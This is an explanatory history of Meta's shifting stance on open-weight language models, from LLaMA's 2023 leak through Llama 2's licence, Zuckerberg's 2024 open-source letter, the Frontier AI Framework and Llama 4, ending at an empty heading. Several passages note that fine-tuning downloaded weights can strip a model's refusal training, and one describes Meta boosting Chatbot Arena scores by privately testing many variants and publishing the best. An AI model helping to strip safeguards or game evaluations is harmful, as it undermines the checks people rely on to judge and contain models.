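# How Meta's position on open-weight AI models changed, from LLaMA in 2023 to the end of 2026

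## Open research at Facebook, the LLaMA leak and the Llama 2 licence (2013 to 2023)

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also builds large language models. These programs learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and can then answer questions and write prose and computer code. From 2023 Meta let people outside the company download many of its models, while OpenAI and Google kept their best ones on their own servers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the fullest case for this policy in an open letter in July 2024. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 the company launched a closed flagship model, and from August 2026 it again released models for download, but not its strongest ones.

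### Weights, and why a release is permanent

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights and a fairly short program to run the calculation can use the model. Users of a closed model send text to the owner's computers and get text back. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot observe them. They can also alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning can make a general model better at medical questions, but it can also undo earlier training that made the model refuse dangerous requests.

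A company that serves a model itself can watch how people use it, cut off a user, or change what the model will do. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told senators in July 2023 that after an uncontrolled release, "it's entirely out of your hands" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*). A developer can stop offering the weights for download or send legal notices to websites, but neither step deletes the copies people have saved on their own disks.

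*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed judging releases of open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with an open model beyond what they could already do with closed models or a web search. It counted any model with widely available weights as open.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight". It comes from software, where the non-profit Open Source Initiative maintains the accepted definition, which requires that anyone may use the program for any purpose. For AI systems, the Initiative later added that developers must publish enough about the data and code for others to build an equivalent system. A company can publish a model's weights without meeting either condition, and such a model is accurately called open-weight. Meta has still usually called its open-weight releases "open source".

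### FAIR, OPT and Galactica

Meta's openness began in FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), the laboratory founded in 2013 by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta at the end of 2025. VentureBeat credited FAIR with Meta's standing as the most open of the big technology companies. FAIR's researchers published papers as academics do, often with the code and the trained models. Their best-known result is PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, which Facebook released in 2017 and handed to an independent foundation in 2022. PyTorch is fully open source, and Meta's competitors use it freely.

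The company was more guarded with its largest language models. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) set out to match GPT-3, the model of 175 billion parameters (individual weights) that OpenAI had built in 2020 and offered only through a paid interface. They released their models of up to 66 billion parameters outright, but researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories had to apply for the 175-billion version. They also published their training code and a logbook of problems. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and took more than 100 machines out of rotation.

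Their reasons were scientific. Few laboratories could afford to train such a model, so few people could find out how one worked or why it produced biased and toxic text. They argued that the research community as a whole should define those harms, and that it could do so only if it had models to study. This argument supports giving weights to researchers, which is consistent with the application form for the largest model, but it does not by itself support giving weights to everybody.

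*Galactica* (2022) describes a Meta model with 120 billion parameters, trained on scientific text and intended to organize scientific knowledge. It scored 68.2% on a test of mathematical formulas, against 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. In November 2022 Meta put up a public demonstration of the model, then took it down after three days, when scientists had shown that it produced fluent but false scientific writing. The weights stayed available. The embarrassment came from the demonstration, which anybody could try in a browser. Two weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which was open to the public in the same way.

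### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023. Zuckerberg presented it as science, writing in a post that "Meta is committed to this open model of research" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases LLaMA to democratize access to large language AI models*, 2023).

The technical idea was to train small models for longer than usual. Earlier researchers had studied how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, and recommended about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 10 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, pointed out that this ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which recurs with every query. Training a smaller model to a given standard takes more text and costs more, but the model is then cheaper to run. They found that a model with 7 billion parameters was still improving after a trillion tokens.

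Meta trained LLaMA in four sizes. It trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each, and the 33- and 65-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion each. Training the largest took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips. All the text came from sources that outsiders could also obtain. The paper lists each source and its share: 67% from the web archive CommonCrawl, 15% from a cleaned version of the same archive, and the rest from GitHub, Wikipedia, books (including a collection called Books3), scientific papers and the question site Stack Exchange.

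Most of the attention went to the 13-billion-parameter model, which beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of the size and ran on a single graphics chip. On the seven common-sense tests for which the paper gives both scores, the smaller model won five, by as much as 78.1 to 60.5 and as little as 79.2 to 78.9, and narrowly lost two. GPT-3 was nearly three years old by then. In their next paper, Meta's researchers conceded that neither LLaMA nor any other public model was a suitable substitute for a finished product such as ChatGPT, whose makers had spent heavily on tuning it to what people want. Still, a GPT-3-class model that fitted on one chip was new, and it meant that people without a data centre could use the weights.

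Officially, only approved applicants could have LLaMA's weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered them for non-commercial research, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", and promised to decide on applications case by case. The list of eligible groups was almost word for word the one from OPT-175B. Meta may not have checked applications closely, as The Decoder noted many Reddit comments saying that it gave access without much questioning.

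### The leak and what people built

On March 3, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. The files spread by BitTorrent, which has downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central copy to remove. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, a user asked Meta to add the torrent link to the project's GitHub page.

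In response to the leak, a Meta spokesperson told Vice (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the release strategy still let Meta "balance responsibility and openness". Meanwhile, Meta sent GitHub a copyright takedown request over a user's copy. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta also said it would not give up open research.

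Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all" because it was still relatively closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that each widely distributed model meant "rolling the dice" on whether somebody would find a dangerous ability in it. He also suggested that Meta was using open access to distinguish itself from its rivals.

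Derivatives appeared within weeks. Stanford researchers, who had the weights under the research licence, fine-tuned LLaMA into Alpaca, a model that follows instructions. A group from several universities made Vicuna, a chatbot, and by April other researchers had combined Vicuna with an image model to make LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures. Willison (2023), in *LLaVA*, thought its results even more impressive than those of a similar recent system. He also noted that its training data came from GPT-4, so the warnings about OpenAI's terms of service that applied to earlier projects applied here too. The company Together used the published list of sources to assemble a copy of LLaMA's training data, called RedPajama, and build new models from it. None of this work required Meta's help, and some of it, such as Alpaca, did not depend on the leak either.

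### The senators' letter

On June 6, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg to complain about the release. They acknowledged that open models let more people find and fix faults and could keep a few large firms from dominating the field. But they objected that Meta "should have known" the weights would get out and had apparently done no meaningful risk assessment beforehand. They also quoted LeCun's view that open models were key to Meta's commercial success, which was hard to reconcile with the description of the release as a leak.

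The letter cited a test as evidence of danger. ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a person's son who needs money, while LLaMA complied. The comparison is a little unfair to LLaMA, since ChatGPT was a finished product trained to refuse such requests and LLaMA was a base model for other developers to build on. But Meta had chosen to distribute the base model, and anyone who had a copy could use it as it was. The actual abuses described in the letter were modest. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford had taken Alpaca's public demo offline after it gave wrong and troubling answers.

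The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what safeguards it had used, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own computers. They also asked whether it had a policy for deciding when a model was too capable to release, and set a deadline of June 15. Meta did not publicly answer these questions in detail. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told staff at a company meeting that Meta kept its "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research". The following week The Information reported that the next version of LLaMA would be open to commercial use.

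Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, defended the release more fully. He told VentureBeat that LLaMA could certainly help people produce spam and disinformation, but that it was smaller and less capable than the leading closed models and not dramatically bigger than models already public. He did not consider its release "an unacceptable risk". This marginal-risk argument seems right for a model of LLaMA's strength. Manning added that the release had made little difference, because a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had since released a better model, Falcon. This second argument is weaker, because Meta could not have relied on Falcon when it released LLaMA in February.

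Amodei told the July hearing that the risks from the open models so far were "relatively limited". But he expected frontier models, the most capable of their time, to be of real help in making biological weapons within two or three years, and he thought that releasing the weights of ever larger models was "going down a very dangerous path".

Meta's view of risk in 2023 appears mainly in passing remarks. According to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, did not fully share OpenAI's position that safety was a reason to keep models closed, and held up Alpaca as an example of gated access. In a July announcement, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama*, the company wrote that an open approach was right for "today's AI models", wording that left room for a different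 answer later. Its researchers called open release a net benefit to society "when done safely". Meta did not name an ability in any of these statements that would make it withhold a model.

### Llama 2

On July 18, 2023, Meta released Llama 2, which it described as "free for research and commercial use" (Meta, 2023), with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The application process remained only as a formality. Meta had counted more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA, according to IT-Online (2023).

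*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) released models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, each in a raw version and a chat version. The 70-billion-parameter model came close to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (68.9 against 70.0), but was far behind on a programming test (29.9 against 48.1). GPT-4 beat it by a wide margin on both.

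The Llama 2 paper covers safety in far more detail than its predecessor. Human raters judged the chat models' answers to about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the team held back a 34-billion-parameter model because it had not had time for enough red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The researchers admitted that they had tested only in English and that their rating standards probably favoured their own models. The form of release was a larger limit, because users could retrain the chat version, which had the safety training, and Meta also released the raw version. Blumenthal acknowledged the better documentation at the July hearing, but suspected that business decisions "may have been driving" Meta's agenda.

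Llama 2's training data was less open than LLaMA's. The first paper itemized its data, which allowed Together to copy it. For Llama 2, the researchers disclosed only that they had used "a new mix" of publicly available text, none of it from Meta's own products or services. The exclusion of Meta's data answered something the senators had asked, but the description was not detailed enough for anyone to rebuild the model.

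Meta's licence for Llama 2 contained two unusual conditions. One required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release to ask for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its "sole discretion". Because only that month counted, a start-up that passed 700 million users later would keep its rights to Llama 2. The clause was aimed at companies that were already very large, and Fortune (2023) singled out Snapchat, which had 750 million users.

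The other condition barred licensees from using Llama 2 or its outputs "to improve any other large language model". This ruled out distillation (training one model on another's answers) unless the result was a version of Llama 2. Alpaca's makers had trained it this way on answers from an OpenAI model, so Meta knew how cheaply it could be done. Meta kept the ban for Llama 3 and lifted it with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) marks up the change line by line.

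Both conditions protected Meta from competitors but did nothing for safety. A separate acceptable-use policy restricted dangerous uses, but Meta had little means of enforcing it against someone running the model in private.

### The quarrel over "open source"

Meta called Llama 2 open source, and the Open Source Initiative objected within days. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it welcomed the release but accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The initiative's definition of open source forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and against fields of endeavour. The 700-million-user clause broke the rule on persons or groups, and the acceptable-use policy broke the rule on fields of endeavour.

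Without disputing Meta's right to keep competitors out, the Initiative argued that open source lets users work without asking anyone's permission, and that nobody can foresee which uses will prove valuable. Meta's policy restricted work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure, where a model might do a lot of good. On this view, even requiring users to obey the law is a problem, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

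Other open-source advocates were split. EleutherAI, a research collective that had released its own models, praised the licence as Meta's most permissive yet but in the same message accused the company of spreading "misinformation" about it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*. Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols, a columnist for The Register, called it "open source washing". Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, agreed that the licence was not an approved one but still saw a step towards moving AI "from the hands of the few to the many", according to Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source*.

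For most developers the practical loss was small, since few of them had 700 million users. The "open source" label mattered more to Meta's standing with lawmakers and programmers, who associated the term with projects like Linux and PyTorch that no single company could close. Meta, by contrast, owned Llama and could change the licence terms with each new version. The Open Source Initiative had asked Meta for a correction, but Meta kept calling Llama open source. A year later, the Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* made the same complaint about Llama 3.

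## Zuckerberg's case for open models at its height (2024)

By early 2024, Meta's investors wanted to know why the company was giving away AI models that were so expensive to build. Zuckerberg answered them on February 1, in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024). He said that by the end of the year Meta would own about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent of about 600,000 including its other hardware. He had previously thought that social and shopping tools needed only some of AI's abilities, but now believed they required "full general intelligence".

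Zuckerberg defended free release with a distinction Meta had long made between general infrastructure, which it published, and its own products, which it kept private. He counted Llama as infrastructure, like PyTorch. He argued that outsiders who used Llama would find its faults and make it cheaper to run, and that Meta could easily adopt their improvements if they all built on the same software. Researchers also liked to work on systems that other people would use, which helped with hiring. Since other open models would exist anyway, Meta would gain little by holding its own back. It also had few sales to lose, because advertising brought in $38.7 billion of its $40.1 billion revenue that quarter.

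Zuckerberg roughly estimated the savings in an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg* (2024). Meta had earlier published its server and data centre designs through its Open Compute Project. Suppliers standardized on them, volumes rose and prices fell, which he said had saved Meta billions of dollars. He expected Meta to spend tens of billions on AI, perhaps more than a hundred billion, so if outsiders made the models run 10% more efficiently, that could be worth billions. He also wanted a share of the revenue when cloud companies resold Llama, and gave this as the reason for the licence's limit on very large firms, though he did not expect the share to bring in much.

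### Llama 3 and the 405-billion-parameter model

Meta released the first two Llama 3 models on April 18, 2024, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Zuckerberg told Patel that the smaller one was nearly as good as the largest Llama 2 model. On July 23, Meta released Llama 3.1, which improved both models and added a third with 405 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) called this largest model "the first frontier-level open source AI model".

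Meta's Llama Team described the training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The largest model learned from 15.6 trillion tokens on up to 16,000 H100 chips. That took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, almost 50 times the figure for the largest Llama 2. (A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion comes to the same number.)

To choose the size, the team trained many small test models, with compute budgets of up to 10²² operations, and found the best balance of parameters and training text at each budget. Extending the trend to the full budget suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. As with the first LLaMA, the team trained the smaller released models for much longer than this balance implied, to save on running costs.

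Few people could run the largest model. Its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H100s. Meta's engineers reduced the numbers to 8 bits so that the model would fit. The company conceded that a model of this size was "challenging" for the average developer, and promoted it partly for training smaller models on its outputs, which the licence now allowed.

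The Llama Team compared the 405-billion model with the leading closed models of the day. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
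| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

Llama was ahead of GPT-4 on all four tests and a little behind GPT-4o. Claude led clearly on the science questions. The programming scores are too close to rank, since the margin of error on Llama's score alone is nearly five points. The team also asked people to compare answers to about 7,000 prompts. These raters put Llama about level with GPT-4. Its results against GPT-4o and Claude were mixed, and it trailed Claude in coding and reasoning.

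"Frontier-level" was therefore a fair, if slightly generous, description in July 2024, though newer models have since overtaken all four. A year earlier, Llama 2 had been 18 points behind GPT-3.5 on the same programming test. Meta had closed most of a large gap, and Zuckerberg had that result when he wrote his letter.

### The July letter

Zuckerberg published "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" on the day of the release, and began it with the history of Linux. In the early days of high-performance computing, the large technology companies each developed a closed version of the operating system Unix. Developers took up Linux because it was cheap and they could change it as they liked. In time it also became more secure and more capable than the closed versions, and it now runs most cloud computers and phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way, and predicted that from 2025 Llama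 models would be the most advanced in the industry.

The analogy is imperfect because Linux improves when thousands of programmers send their changes back into one shared program, while a company that fine-tunes Llama ends up with a separate model. Outsiders can mostly send back methods and software that runs the models faster. These are worth having, as the Open Compute savings suggest, but Meta still has to pay the main expense, training the next Llama, itself.

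In the letter, Zuckerberg argued that Llama gave developers control. They could retrain it on their own data and run it on their own machines, so nothing confidential went to a supplier. No supplier could change the model they relied on or raise its price. He also said that running the 405-billion-parameter model cost about half as much as using GPT-4o. These advantages were real and depended very little on whether Llama met anybody's definition of open source.

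Zuckerberg explained Meta's own interest in open models mainly by pointing to its experience with Apple. Meta reaches most of its users through phones whose software Apple or Google controls. He complained, in TIME's summary, that Apple takes a cut of Meta's revenue through its App Store and limits what Meta can build. He had told Patel more bluntly that Apple sometimes just told Meta "nope, you're not launching that". He feared that a handful of companies with closed models would gain the same power over AI products.

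That is a good reason for Meta to build its own model, but it does not explain why Meta should give the model away. Zuckerberg argued that a Llama used only by Meta would lose out as the closed Unixes had, because nobody else would build tools and services around it. He added that competition was so strong that releasing any one model gave competitors little advantage, and that selling access to models was not Meta's business. It was OpenAI's and Anthropic's business, and he suggested that this might explain some of their warnings about open release.

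Meta had interests of its own. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* described the release as an attempt to shape the AI industry "in ways that favor Meta". The letter was also well timed for a political fight over two bills, California's SB 1047 and the federal ENFORCE Act, which TIME noted would both have limited the models that companies could release openly. Elon Musk and Jack Dorsey praised the letter, as did many venture capitalists, some of whom were campaigning against such rules. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 that September.

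### The conditions Zuckerberg gave in April

Three months before the letter, Zuckerberg had been much more guarded. He told Patel that nobody should be "dogmatic" about how they planned to develop AI, and said, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He said Meta would not release a model if its abilities changed in kind and the company felt that releasing it would be irresponsible.

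Patel asked what sort of change he had in mind. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract, but said that a model's behaviour mattered less than whether Meta could mitigate it. He agreed with Patel that people with the weights can use further training to weaken a model's safeguards, which makes mitigation a much harder test for an open model than for a closed one. Patel also wanted Meta to write down in advance which findings would stop a release, as other laboratories had done. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point" about existential risk, but said that Meta was concentrating on everyday harms such as fraud and incitement to violence. He expected those to remain the main problem for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after.

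Zuckerberg's support for open models also had a commercial condition. Patel asked whether Meta would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop if it were entirely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg replied. He said the calculation would be "trickier" if the model became "more of the product itself", because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He did not think AI had reached that point.

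This second condition follows from what he had told investors in February. Meta published infrastructure and kept products private, so its policy on Llama depended on whether Llama was infrastructure or a product, and could change without any change of principle. Zuckerberg himself brought up the suspicion that openness was a phase, saying that many investors assumed it must be "the temporary time between which you're making things proprietary". He compared them to Romans who could only think of peace as a pause between wars.

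The July letter contained little of this caution. Zuckerberg wrote that open source would make the world "more prosperous and safer", and Meta's release post described the company as "committed to openly accessible AI". He left out the April conditions without retracting them, so a developer who read only the letter could reasonably have taken it as a promise.

### Would open models be safer?

The letter divided harm into two kinds. Unintentional harm occurs when a model gives bad advice or goes wrong in some other way that nobody wanted. Zuckerberg argued that open models would do better here because more people could examine them, and that open-source software has tended to be more secure for the same reason. Outsiders can test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, but they cannot read billions of weights as a programmer reads code, and a correction does not reach copies that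 people have already downloaded. Meta also did not open everything to inspection. In *Meta conducts limited safety testing of Llama 3.1*, the Center for AI Policy complained that Meta had said only that its training data came from "a variety of data sources".

Zuckerberg argued that a balance of power would protect against intentional harm. If everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to stop criminals. He had told Patel that he worried less about AI being widespread than about an untrustworthy government or company having a far stronger AI than everyone else.

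Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to keep themselves in power. Chaudhry, who is from Pakistan, added that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation were a much greater danger to countries with young institutions and little money. Zuckerberg's argument depends on defenders having more computing power than attackers, and defenders in those countries may not.

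Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group Control AI, said that attackers need to succeed only once. "A virus can spread and kill in days", while getting a treatment to people can take years. Computing power helps a defender most where the defence is software, for instance in finding and fixing security holes before an attacker does, and does much less to speed up a vaccine trial. Patel had raised the same problem in April, and Zuckerberg had replied, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that." He suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training, and called biological weapons something "we need to watch out for".

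For Llama 3.1 itself, Meta had better evidence than these general arguments. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a test of the model's marginal risk, or "uplift", in hacking. Sixty-two Meta volunteers, half of them experts, did one exercise with only the internet to help them, then a second of similar difficulty with the 405-billion-parameter model as well. The model made no significant difference to the experts or the non-experts. Because everyone used the model only in the second exercise, the study could not fully separate its effect from practice or from differences between the exercises.

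In the study of chemical and biological weapons, pairs of people with low or moderate skill spent six hours planning a fictitious attack. The control group used only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3. Specialists graded the plans, and those made with Llama 3 were not significantly better. The team judged the risk from release to be low, which was reasonable on this evidence for a model of mid-2024. The result does not apply to stronger models, which is why Patel's request for written limits mattered.

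### China and the American military

Zuckerberg's last major argument was against closing the best models to keep them from China, as some Americans wanted. He thought this "will not work", because China was good at espionage and most technology companies were far from secure enough to protect their weights. If all models were closed, he expected a few big companies and America's adversaries to have the best AI, while universities and small businesses went without. Miotti replied in TIME that Zuckerberg "admits that advanced AI technology is easily stolen" and proposes "to just give it to them for free".

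Releasing the weights does give something away, because stealing them takes effort and may fail, and a company can improve its security. But developers can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by training on its answers. Just Security noted that Qwen, a leading Chinese model from Alibaba, still told users that it was Anthropic's closed model Claude, which suggests that its training data included text written by Claude.

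The argument gained a concrete case on November 1, 2024, when the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a June paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions, and hoped later to use it for strategic planning and command. They wrote that it beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone was using it. Reuters also found a paper from a state-owned aircraft maker on using Llama 2 to train electronic-warfare jamming strategies.

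Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Pomfret and Pang that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". That was true, but Meta had no practical way to stop it. Joelle Pineau, also of Meta, pointed out that the researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogues, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little misleading, because Llama had already been trained on trillions of tokens and fine-tuning needs far fewer. But she was probably right that such a small dataset added little military capability.

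In a statement quoted in Meyer's *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (2024), Meta also called the role of one "outdated" American model "irrelevant" when Chinese companies were releasing their own open models as fast as American ones, or faster. This seems right for ChatBIT, but it is an awkward defence for a company that was also presenting its models as a strategic asset for the United States. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, drew the opposite lesson and called for the ENFORCE Act. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) said the act could effectively stop American developers from releasing weights at all.

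On November 4, three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI was fine-tuning it for tasks such as planning operations and "identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". The Chinese researchers had wanted to use ChatBIT for similar purposes. A Meta spokesman said the offer extended to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (AllSides, *Meta Permits Its A.I. Models to Be Used for U.S. Military Purposes*, 2024).

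Meyer doubted that Meta could have assembled so many partners in a few days, but thought that reactions like McCaul's were part of the motive. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, had made the underlying argument since at least March, when he told the Commerce Department that if America restricted open models, other countries' technology might "become the global norm" (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence*, 2024). In November he wrote that a worldwide open standard for AI was likely to emerge "whether the United States engages or not", as Linux and Android had, and that it should be American.

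Llama's acceptable-use policy still prohibited "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", and AIhub's *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) accused Meta of breaking its own rules. Meta treated the new access as an exception to them. The Chinese military researchers had ignored the ban, which had only restrained organizations that feared breaking a contract with Meta, such as Lockheed Martin. The exception therefore made a practical difference to American contractors.

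## DeepSeek, Llama 4 and the "Personal Superintelligence" memo (January to July 2025)

In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and Meta no longer had the leading open-weight model. R1 was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek had trained it largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. DeepSeek reported that R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, in those subjects. Meta had not released a reasoning model. R1 came with the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with none of Llama's limits on very large companies or types of use.

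R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many for most people to run, so DeepSeek also published six smaller models made by distillation. It fine-tuned existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. Four of the six started from Alibaba's Qwen models and two from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Zuckerberg had hoped that releasing Llama openly would lead outsiders to improve it, and Meta could now download versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

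### The Frontier AI Framework

On February 3, Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework*, which lists the findings that would lead the company to withhold a model or stop developing it. Dwarkesh Patel had asked Zuckerberg for such a list in April 2024, and Meta had signed international safety commitments the following month. The framework applies to models that match or exceed the most capable in existence.

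Meta started from six outcomes it wanted to prevent. Three involve hacking and fraud: a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, automated discovery and use of serious software flaws before defenders can fix them, and widespread economic damage from automated scams. The other three involve weapons: people with little skill acquiring known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact, skilled groups acquiring high-impact biological weapons, and skilled groups developing biological weapons with new capabilities. For each outcome, Meta wrote "threat scenarios" describing essential steps toward it. It then defined three levels of risk by how much a model would help somebody carry out a scenario.

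| Level | Finding | Rule | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant help | Meta may release it | Depends on the form of release |
| High | Significant help, but not enough to make a scenario possible | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team |
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |

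"Uniquely enable" means that the scenario would not happen without this model. Meta also planned to compare what people could do with the model to what they could already do with existing resources, including other AI models. This is a strict version of the marginal-risk test, and it becomes easier to pass as competitors release stronger models, so R1 made it slightly harder to classify a future Llama as dangerous.

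Meta set no numerical thresholds because it thought the science of testing was not good enough, and it left the final judgement to senior managers. Its proposed safeguards included fine-tuning and filters against misuse. Users of an open model can remove both, which makes them much weaker. But Meta required its testers to consider how the model would be released and what tools an attacker might add. A model could therefore be safe enough to use inside WhatsApp but too dangerous to offer for download. This gave Meta a written safety reason to keep some weights private, though it still said it intended "to continue to openly release models".

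### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models on April 5 and previewed a third, which it was still training. All three used a mixture-of-experts design, new to Llama but already in use at DeepSeek. Some layers of such a model contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In Maverick, the larger of the two released models, each of these layers sends a token to one shared expert and one of 128 others. The computer must hold all the weights in memory but uses only a small share of them for each token. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives the models' sizes.

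| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | Released |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | Released |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | Not released |

Scout could fit on a single H100 chip if users stored its weights as 4-bit numbers. Meta used Behemoth mainly as a teacher, distilling its abilities into Maverick. Meta reported that Maverick beat GPT-4o on many tests and roughly matched DeepSeek's V3 in reasoning and coding, with less than half the active parameters. V3 was the non-reasoning model from which DeepSeek had made R1. Meta did not claim to match R1, and it praised Behemoth only in comparison with other "non-reasoning models". Llama 4 therefore had no equivalent to R1, which was DeepSeek's main advance.

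The announcement also advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, the website that runs Chatbot Arena. Visitors there put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The score came from an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, not the model that people could download. Meta disclosed this in its post, but LMArena said the company should have been clearer that it had tuned this version to please voters. The downloadable Maverick later ranked far lower.

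LMArena also let some companies test several models privately and publish only the score they liked. Using votes collected from January to March 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) traced 27 private models to Meta, all tested shortly before Llama 4's release, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on LMArena's separate ranking for vision models, for a total of 43.

Private testing can raise a company's published score even when none of its models is better than the others. Each measured score reflects the model's real strength plus some luck in the voting. If a company tests *N* versions and publishes the best result, the expected maximum is higher than the expected score of any one of them:

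E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

Here β̂ₖ is the measured score of version *k*. To check this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model. They scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, but a company free to choose between the scores would have published 1069. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

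The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private models, so they could not measure how much Meta had gained. Many of them worked at Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena had also permitted the private testing. The more serious complaint is that Meta advertised the score of a model nobody could download.

Critics also alleged, as *Life After Llama* recalls, that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark questions. Meta denied it. In January 2026, after leaving the company, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had not run the Llama 4 team and disagreed with Meta's new direction, but he was well placed to hear what the team had done. His remarks support the complaint that Meta chose flattering versions of the model, but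 not the allegation about training data.

Meta finished training Behemoth but repeatedly postponed its release, and in May the company's engineers reportedly doubted that the model improved enough on earlier ones, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site.

### Scale AI and Meta Superintelligence Labs

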